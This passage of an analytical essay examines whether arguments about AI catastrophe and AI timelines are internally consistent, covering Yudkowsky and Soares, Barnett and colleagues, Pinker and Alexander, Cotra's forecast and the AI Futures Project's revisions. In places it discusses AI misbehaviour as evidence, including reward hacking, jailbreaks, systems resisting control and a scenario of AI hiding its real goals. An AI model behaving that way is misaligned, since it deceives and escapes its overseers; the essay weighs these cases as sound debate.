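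Barnett and colleagues also argue that the misbehaviour on the list is human rather than alien, since Hitler, for example, was a person. This is a good reply to the claim that AI has alien drives, but a weaker reason to think that AI is safe, since a very powerful system with ordinary human vices could also do terrible harm. One commenter on the forum pointed out that researchers knew about cheating long before Yudkowsky wrote about AI. In a paper from 1998, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. If ordinary faults in training often produce bad behaviour, aligned systems will show it more than 1 per cent of the time. If they show it 4 per cent of the time, a bad result would raise the credence only from 0.5 to 0.56.

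**Nobody can predict an AI's preferences, and they will almost certainly be bad.** Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These claims differ in scope, so both can be true. A person who buys one of a million lottery tickets can't predict which will win but can be nearly sure that theirs won't. Similarly, someone could have no idea what an AI will want and still be confident that it won't want what we want.

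The second claim does need the further premise that preferences we could live with are very unlikely, because a tiny share of the possibilities can still hold most of the probability. Barnett and colleagues say that most of the goals a colleague could have in sharing biscuits are not generous, but generosity is still by far the most likely one. They think training similarly makes good preferences likely, because it adjusts every connection in an AI's network, whereas evolution could influence human brains only through genes. A commenter replied that developers make those adjustments using simple scoring rules chosen largely by feel, so they have much less control than this suggests. This disagreement is about causes, the most common source of the clashes that Koçak and colleagues found.

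**People get one try, and slow progress wouldn't help.** Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers face a "gap between before and after" AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone, and that every safety measure must work the first time once it does. They apply this argument to slow progress too. In their supplement, they compare AI systems to dragons, which will roast their captors once they are grown, however long that takes.

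The second claim is a fallback in case the first is wrong. Even if AI improved slowly, there would be a last day on which people could correct their mistakes. Since Yudkowsky and Soares would expect disaster either way, showing that progress won't be sudden does not refute their forecast. Barnett and colleagues therefore attack the fallback. They say there will be a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not in others, as Microsoft can now, and people will be able to learn from the problems they see.

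Yudkowsky and Soares must reply that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to stronger ones, yet the misbehaviour they list comes from weaker systems. The two positions are consistent, because a weak system can reveal a problem without proving that a fix will still work in a stronger one. But treating the two kinds of evidence differently is a second asymmetry that favours their conclusion, and they need a separate argument for it.

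### Two pairs from Barnett and colleagues

The Mechanize founders contradict themselves about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They call the work "fundamentally untestable" and say the theory never makes clear predictions in advance. But they also say that AI systems are rarely if ever caught plotting to kill everyone, though that is what "Y&S's theory would most naturally predict", and that the list of misbehaviour supports the opposite conclusion. If these observations count against the theory, it is testable.

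The essay makes both claims about the same theory, so as worded it contradicts itself. It could easily fix this by saying that the theory has two readings, one that predicts plots today and is doing badly, and one that predicts nothing until AI is superhuman and so can't be tested yet. The claims would then be alternatives. The essay comes close to this when it suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpreted their old claims or had always kept them vague. But the fix weakens its case, because the second reading might still be true, and being untestable doesn't make it improbable.

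Barnett and colleagues treat the everyday friendliness of AI systems as "direct evidence" about the systems' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same systems act strangely when given exotic inputs such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that this shows little about superintelligent AI, because there is no reason to expect that its inputs will be chosen to trip it up.

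This pair reverses the one about good and bad behaviour, and the verdict is similar. One claim is about ordinary use and the other is about deliberate attacks, so both can be true. But now the optimists have to choose a row in the table too. Everyday friendliness is strong evidence of safety only if misaligned systems would often misbehave in everyday use. In that case, a clear instance of everyday misbehaviour would be very strong evidence of danger, unless safe systems often misbehave as well. Barnett and colleagues say that such behaviour is rare, which is a good answer if they are counting conversations. But a system that misbehaves in one of every million conversations and has ten million a day will misbehave about ten times a day.

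Their reason for setting jailbreaks aside is also open to doubt. People already attack AI systems on purpose, and they would have more reason to attack more powerful ones.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks debates reward showmanship. The letter defends his view that most "doomer" scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. The first of its four arguments is that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing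 and experimenting.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that he needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, by any ordinary use of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He thinks progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human level.

He also found what looks like a contradiction between Pinker's support for *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests, and his view of intelligence as a bundle of separate skills. Psychologists infer *g* from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. The two claims have different scopes, though, because a correlation among people's test scores doesn't put a person and a machine on one scale. Alexander argues that the pattern extends to rats, other primates, birds and AI systems,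 since the models that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and predicting politics. That makes it harder for Pinker to confine *g* to humans, but it doesn't make any system all-knowing, and Alexander's argument doesn't require one to be.

Pinker has accused pessimists of contradicting themselves too. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that their scenarios need people brilliant enough to build a superhuman AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He wrote that they also need an AI that can outwit everyone yet wreaks havoc by misunderstanding a simple instruction. The first combination is possible, because the people who build a system and the people who rush it into use may have different skills and face different pressures. The second would be a problem for a scenario in which an AI destroys the world by mistake, but not for the arguments of Yudkowsky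 and Soares, or Dung, because the AI they fear could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

Alexander's most damaging claim is that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent, and in 2023 said of the chatbots of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". AI improved enormously each time. Pinker may not have contradicted himself, since the argument that systems have particular strengths doesn't depend on progress stopping. But if he thought a catastrophe unlikely partly because he doubted AI would progress, he should have become more worried when those doubts turned out wrong, unless something else reassured him.

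Pessimists have to answer the same question. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly. Many pessimists also used to fear a program that would suddenly improve itself on a few computers in a basement, whereas the best current systems need enormous data centres. Some now fear something like the scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a company's systems gradually learn to hide their real goals. A new scenario can support an old estimate of the risk, but it would be a coincidence if the estimate came out exactly the same.

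Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), turned to Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which are one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker has some support from Carlsmith, whose estimate changed with his mood. But Alexander's two figures come from separate posts, and the higher one dates from 2023, so they don't contradict each other. They also differ by less than a factor of two. Pinker's "preposterous" avoids inconsistent estimates only because it isn't a number, and a reader can't check it against anything else he believes.

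*Varieties of Doom*, by a writer who sometimes gives "p(doom)" as 12 per cent, warns that "doom" mixes up several outcomes. Alexander's figures are for extinction, while Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments also cover outcomes in which people survive but lose all power. Pinker says *AI 2027* treats 2027 as the most likely year, but in the passage he quotes, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so 2027 can't be the scenario's year for extinction.

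Only one of the six pairs from named authors, counting Pinker's views on *g*, is a contradiction. It is the optimists', and they could remove it by dropping the word "untestable". The two pairs about good and bad behaviour matter more, because each camp's forecast depends on them. Each camp can coherently discount the behaviour that doesn't suit it. The camps could find out who is right by writing down, before the next generation of AI systems arrives, how often they expect it to misbehave in ordinary use if it is misaligned and how often if it isn't.

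## Checking the arguments about the speed of progress on both sides

People who forecast the speed of AI progress have had to revise their dates, and many wrote down their reasons each time, so readers can check whether a date moved when an argument changed. Among those who expect fast progress, Ajeya Cotra, who published a forecast in 2020, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, have left two of the fullest records.

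### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate depended on how much computing the training would take and how fast the available computing was growing. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, but nobody knew how many a transformative AI would need. Cotra therefore based several guesses on biology, called anchors, and averaged them, giving more weight to those she found more plausible. One of the lowest was the computing that a human brain does as a person grows up. The highest was all the computing that animal brains did during evolution.

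Scott Alexander traced what happened next in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post from February 2026.

| Forecast | Even odds by | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report, 2020 | early 2050s | |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 2040 | She lowered the bar for "transformative", among other things |
| Tom Davidson's version, 2023 | 2043 | Davidson added AI speeding up AI research |
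| Davidson's version with newer data, 2025 | 2030 | John Crox replaced the growth rates with measured ones |

Every revision brought the date forward. Three people made them, so they don't show that any one forecaster was slow to react. The last revision is the most informative, because the argument stayed the same while the date moved by 13 years. Cotra and Davidson had expected the effective computing available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were nearly right about spending and the price of chips. But they assumed that better methods would make each operation about 30 per cent more productive every year, and the actual gain was about 200 per cent.

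Some simplified arithmetic shows how much depended on that figure. Suppose training has to become 10¹² times larger than GPT-3's, which is roughly the distance Alexander describes, and growth stays constant. (Cotra's model expected growth to slow, so its dates were later.)

| Growth in effective computing per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times, as Cotra and Davidson expected | 22 | 2042 |
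| 4.7 times, using the gain from better methods in Cotra's main source | 18 | 2038 |
| 10.7 times, as measured | 12 | 2032 |

The middle row bears on a dispute about whether Cotra chose her inputs to suit a conclusion. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She adjusted that rate towards slower progress. One reader of Alexander's post suspected that social pressure had largely decided her answer in advance, and that with a better figure for this input she would have changed another to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had almost no other evidence, and that rounding the figure the other way would still have made her forecast far too late. By the simplified arithmetic he is mostly right, since using the study's figure unchanged recovers only four of the ten missing years.

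The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision changed about five other things, so she had other inputs to adjust. For example, she decided that an AI able to automate most AI research would count as transformative. Cotra said this revision came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events, so the revision is hard for anyone else to check.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, changed each input in the same spreadsheet to what he thought correct and got about 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if one method could give either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central role. The dates fit his account, since his own estimate moved from about 2050 early in 2020 to 2030 that November, and Cotra published her draft in between. But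 GPT-3 also came out during that time and could have had the same effect.

The best evidence against the suspicion that Cotra chose a convenient figure for progress in methods is that she wrote in her report that she had spent less time on it than on any other main input. Someone hiding a convenient choice would be unlikely to draw attention to it. Her real error was being too sure of her overall forecast, which gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

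Cotra's 2022 probabilities also show that forecasts can be coherent and still look odd. She gave about 10 per cent by 2026, 15 per cent by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. These rise with time, as they must, but they imply a chance of about 2.5 per cent a year at first, then 1.25, then 3.3. Readers asked why the chance would dip in the late 2020s. They also asked about a drop after 2040, which Cotra had a reason for: companies couldn't keep increasing their spending at the same rate.

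### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which the forecaster Eli Lifland joined. The table gives the year by which each thought there was an even chance of having an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the last row applies a shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

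| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the dates of late 2025 as a retreat from 2027, but they were comparing a median, the year by which a forecaster gives 50 per cent odds, with a most likely year. The scenario used 2027 because its authors considered it the most likely single year, and titotal noted in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that it was not the median for any of them. Suppose someone gives 5 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028 and 12 to 2029. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2029. Kokotajlo's date did slip, from 2027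 in December 2022 to 2030 in November 2025, but it was about four and a half years away both times. A date can slip like this without any error, as an earlier example showed.

When the project moved a date, it usually gave a reason that supported the direction of the change. After titotal's critique, the group corrected its model and dropped one of its arguments that progress would keep accelerating. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033, citing those corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

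In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long they take skilled people. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), horizons were growing faster than the group had expected, and Kokotajlo now thought they would need to reach only one year, not three, for coding to be fully automated. The faster growth was measured, but the lower requirement was his judgement, based on how impressive one new model was. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months. That is a large part of the change in his date for automated coding, which moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

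In August the group changed its argument but moved its dates by only about half a year. In April it had called time horizons the best single piece of evidence for this forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" and preferred to ask how much faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The three methods they now used gave similar dates, which surprised and encouraged them.

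Different methods could also give similar dates because forecasters chose inputs with a date in mind, so it helps to see how much freedom the new method allows. In its simple form, a forecaster subtracts 1 from the present speed-up and assumes that the result keeps doubling until the speed-up reaches 20. The update gives each of these inputs as a serious estimate or a limit.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Coding fully automated |
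|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's central estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic staff | November 2027 |
| 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 times (Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

A forecaster who wanted to keep an old date could easily do so within these limits. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have chosen his doubling time to make progress look faster, because he used a slower one than the surveys suggested, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected a slower one. Still, the agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks.

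### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the evidence had changed and the forecasts moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined its arrival as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving by 2029.

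The biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also offered what it called a guess, that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

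Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be, which is 1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. The table shows how the answer depends on both figures.

| METR's estimate of total speed-up | If AI caused 40% of the extra speed | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 1.9 times | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 times | 1.76 | 2.52 |

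In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Bayes' rule demands a large update after a surprise like that. The authors also looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. However, the surprise is only as reliable as the figures behind it, and one of them is a guess.

They supported the new date with five simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. Three start from what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work, so all three could be wrong together.

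Over the whole record, the group's dates followed its arguments fairly well, except in August, and even then the group announced its change of method.

### Two claims that seem to conflict

In August the group wrote that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. In November it wrote that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Nearly the same people made both claims, but both can be true because they differ in scope. The first is an average over many predictions, about such things as test scores and revenue, and the second concerns one quantity.

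The average has had its own problems. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put it at about 65 per cent. They rejected another way of averaging the same results, which gave 75 or 84 and would have made their scenario look better, because they thought it a worse indicator. A critic noted that, by their own scoring, the speed-up from AI tools had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. If the speed-up was that far behind in February and ahead in November, either it grew extremely fast or the two figures measure different things. They do come from different methods, one about how much AI helps staff and the other about how fast the company's models improve. Anyone who relies on "five months ahead" should say which method they trust, and why.

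The title of the November update is also stronger than its text. The title says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all", but the authors give only a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI better than top experts at nearly everything will exist before 2028.

A different objection is that people with such forecasts don't behave as though they believed them. In a long and careful post after the November update, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20 per cent. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that such researchers are sincere but finds their calm very strange, because most people who believed this would be distraught. The calm may explain why outsiders doubt these researchers, but it doesn't contradict their forecasts, because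 a tone isn't a claim about the odds.

### What sceptics said AI could not do

Sceptics have made many statements whose dates are known, but few include a probability. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT cannot tell the possible from the impossible.

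By late 2026 these claims looked weak. AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. Proof-checking software only rejects wrong steps, and something had to find the right ones, so it is a weak defense of Chomsky to say that the software separated the possible from the impossible. Chomsky was writing about whether chatbots think, not about dates, so he had made no forecast to revise.

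For other people it is possible to see whether the conclusion moved when the reason fell.

Lifland once expected slow progress. In 2021 his median forecast for AI was 2060, partly because he thought that people drawn to AI safety tend to expect AI soon and that he should discount their dates. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after he had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, and then to 2038 after further surprises.

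Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in June 2025 that human-level AI was not around the corner, mainly because models couldn't learn on the job as people do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists him among those who revised their forecasts after the METR report, and Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. METR's report was about speed, not about learning on the job, so it is worth asking Patel whether he still holds his earlier reason and, if not, what changed his mind.

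Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained his long timelines to Patel in October 2025. FutureSearch (2025) read his argument as being about what was holding back coding agents, and quoted him describing the bottleneck as "Actually making it work." By August 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI was doubling the speed of software engineers at the leading companies. Karpathy's reason is therefore much weaker now, and any forecast date that depended on it should be earlier.

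Of these four, Pinker, whose doubts about progress the previous section described, comes closest to keeping a conclusion after one of his reasons for it failed, though he has others.

A sceptic can consistently keep the same timeline after a new AI result if they had already expected it. Rohin Shah has complained that people expect him to shorten his timeline after each result without asking what he had expected. Epoch AI make a similar point about the founders of Mechanize, whose timelines are longer than Lifland's. The main difference is that the founders think benchmarks reveal less about progress towards human-level AI, so high scores give them less reason to shorten their timelines. That position is consistent if they held it before the scores came in.

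*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post from 2025, took the safest course and registered predictions. It predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving", would not have fully automated AI research, and would not have done anything particularly scary. If METR's guess is right, the first prediction may be wrong, depending on what "meaningfully" covers. One argument from the discussion has already aged badly. It compared a language model to a person who must stop thinking every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else, and who could therefore never solve a deep problem.

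A commenter doubted that anyone should be impressed if the sceptic's predictions came true. Lifland's even-odds date in 2025 was in the 2030s, so he also expected people to still be doing some AI research at the end of 2027. If he gave that an 80 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 99 per cent, the outcome would favour the sceptic's view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.24.

### From "it cannot" to "it will spread slowly"

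*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of these claims from their speed and scale. It sets out three beliefs that many people in AI safety hold: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world almost at once. Williams, a philosopher who leans towards scepticism, thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale, and that the people he affectionately calls crazy are right about the direction.

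His distinction separates several claims that the word "sceptic" runs together.

| Claim | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do a certain task | An AI doing it | Many such claims have failed |
| AI will improve slowly | Faster progress on a measure chosen beforehand | Time horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024, against about seven over the whole period since 2019 |
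| AI will stay uneven and fall short of superintelligence | A system better than the best people at nearly everything | Still open |
| The economy will change slowly, however good AI gets | Very fast growth, or AI doing most office work | Still open |

A sceptic who loses the first claim can move down to the fourth and reach the same conclusion, that life will go on much as before. A critic may see this as the kettle borrower giving his next answer. The strongest reply is that slow adoption was always a separate argument, and the dates support this for some people. In February 2025, before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved any famous problem, the economist Tyler Cowen published his reasons for expecting a relatively slow take-off. People who aren't sceptics also make the argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who expects AI to improve fast, starts from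 a median of about ten years for AI to spread through the economy, since the personal computer took about twenty.

A sceptic who becomes convinced that AI will be good enough to transform the economy can still argue that slow adoption makes a transformation unlikely, but they should raise their forecast. Suppose that in 2023 they gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would be good enough by 2035, and a 10 per cent chance that, if it were, businesses would adopt it in time. Their forecast of a transformation was 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. If they later become certain that AI will be good enough, the forecast should rise to 10 per cent. They can still call a transformation unlikely, but it is five times as likely as before. If they keep the forecast at 2 per cent, they must have cut their estimate of the chance of timely adoption from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and they should explain why. The only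 exception is a sceptic who thought AI's ability made no difference to the forecast, in which case its limitations were never part of their argument.

People can also agree on the direction of progress while disagreeing widely about its speed, as when one expects superintelligence in 2029 and another in 2129. Williams admits that no sceptical argument he knows is conclusive, and says this should weigh heavily on what society decides. But his general reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, which gives a starting point for a forecast but not a date. A reader would need his probabilities for particular years to learn how far his forecast is from Kokotajlo's.

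Williams also thinks that the record on capabilities favours the crazy people over many of their critics. He contrasts the 2.3 per cent chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold with a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that has held up well, but this compares only one bad forecast with one good one. The AI Futures Project has missed in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred through 2025, while progress had outpaced the August 2026 model by November.

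### Useless tools that take everyone's job

Critics of AI are often accused of saying both that its tools are useless and that they will replace most workers. One person can consistently make both claims only if they think managers will replace workers because they believe the advertising, and that the replacement will go badly. But usually different people make the two claims, and treating them as one person's view is the Goomba fallacy again.

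The technology critic Paris Marx is an obvious person to check for a contradiction. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products look powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harms, and Wennerberg asked about the gap between the two kinds of protest at one of Marx's book talks. Marx's position would be contradictory if the ordinary harms depended on the products being powerful. But the main harm Wennerberg mentions is the building of data centres, which affects the people nearby however well the chatbots work, so Marx is consistent in these statements.

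*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) is a better test, because one person makes both claims in one essay. Recht compares forecasters of AI doom with those who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. He says charts and simulations gave the earlier forecasters an "illusory objectivity", and he thinks AI forecasters have the same. Later he writes that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", distilled from the wishes of engineers and executives whose companies have trillions of dollars to spend on making them come true.

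Both claims can be true, since a company's plan may succeed without being an objective measurement, but they have opposite effects on the forecast. The food forecasts of the 1970s failed, but nobody was spending trillions to cause a famine. If powerful companies are trying to build what the AI forecasters describe, that failure is a poor reason to expect the AI forecasts to fail. Recht gives no probability, and he ends by saying that the companies' desires should scare us, so he may not expect the forecasts to fail. He objects mainly on political grounds, because technical forecasts let a few experts settle questions that affect everybody, and he could be right about that even if every forecast came true.

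His idea about design documents implies a rough prediction that things companies can buy will keep closer to the scenario's schedule than things they have to discover. The first scoring of *AI 2027* fit this prediction, with company revenue at about 80 per cent of the predicted level and the speed-up from AI tools at 17 per cent. The November estimate, if it holds, is evidence against it.

### Fixing a date in advance

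People made all the revisions above after the event, but in June 2025 a writer called Valentine suggested planning one in advance. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine proposed that if the world felt basically the same in January 2028, people worried about AI should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a level the owner chose while calm.

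Valentine suspected that some of the fear came from old personal pain that people project onto the world. If so, catastrophe would always seem close, and people would replace each missed date with a slightly later one. Valentine also expected people to make the excuse that the warning had prevented the disaster, and asked the community to work out in advance how to tell whether that was true or the fear had been projection.

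Most of the objections were about the date. One commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines expected human-level AI between about 2032 and 2037, so they would learn almost nothing from a quiet 2028. Suppose a pessimist gave a 15 per cent chance of an unmistakable crisis before 2028, and someone who thinks the danger imaginary gave none. The likelihood ratio for reaching 2028 without a crisis is then 0.85. A pessimist who was 50 per cent sure of their view should drop to 46 per cent, so giving up would be a large overreaction. Another commenter preferred 2032 or 2034, because companies won't be able to keep expanding their computing at the present rate much beyond 2030. Valentine seems to have accepted the point, since one critic came to understand that Valentine no longer favoured the policy.

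The trigger was vague as well. Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and a world where AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis would already feel different from June 2025. A numerical threshold would work better, such as one for METR's time horizon or for the share of AI research that people still do.

January 2028 has since become a fair test for one group, though. The November update forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If its forecasters put the chance at 60 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 5, and no such AI exists on New Year's Day 2028, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42. Somebody who had trusted both equally should then give the forecasters' view a weight of only about 30 per cent. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, so for the test to work, the forecasters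 would have to say before the date how much of a slowdown would count.
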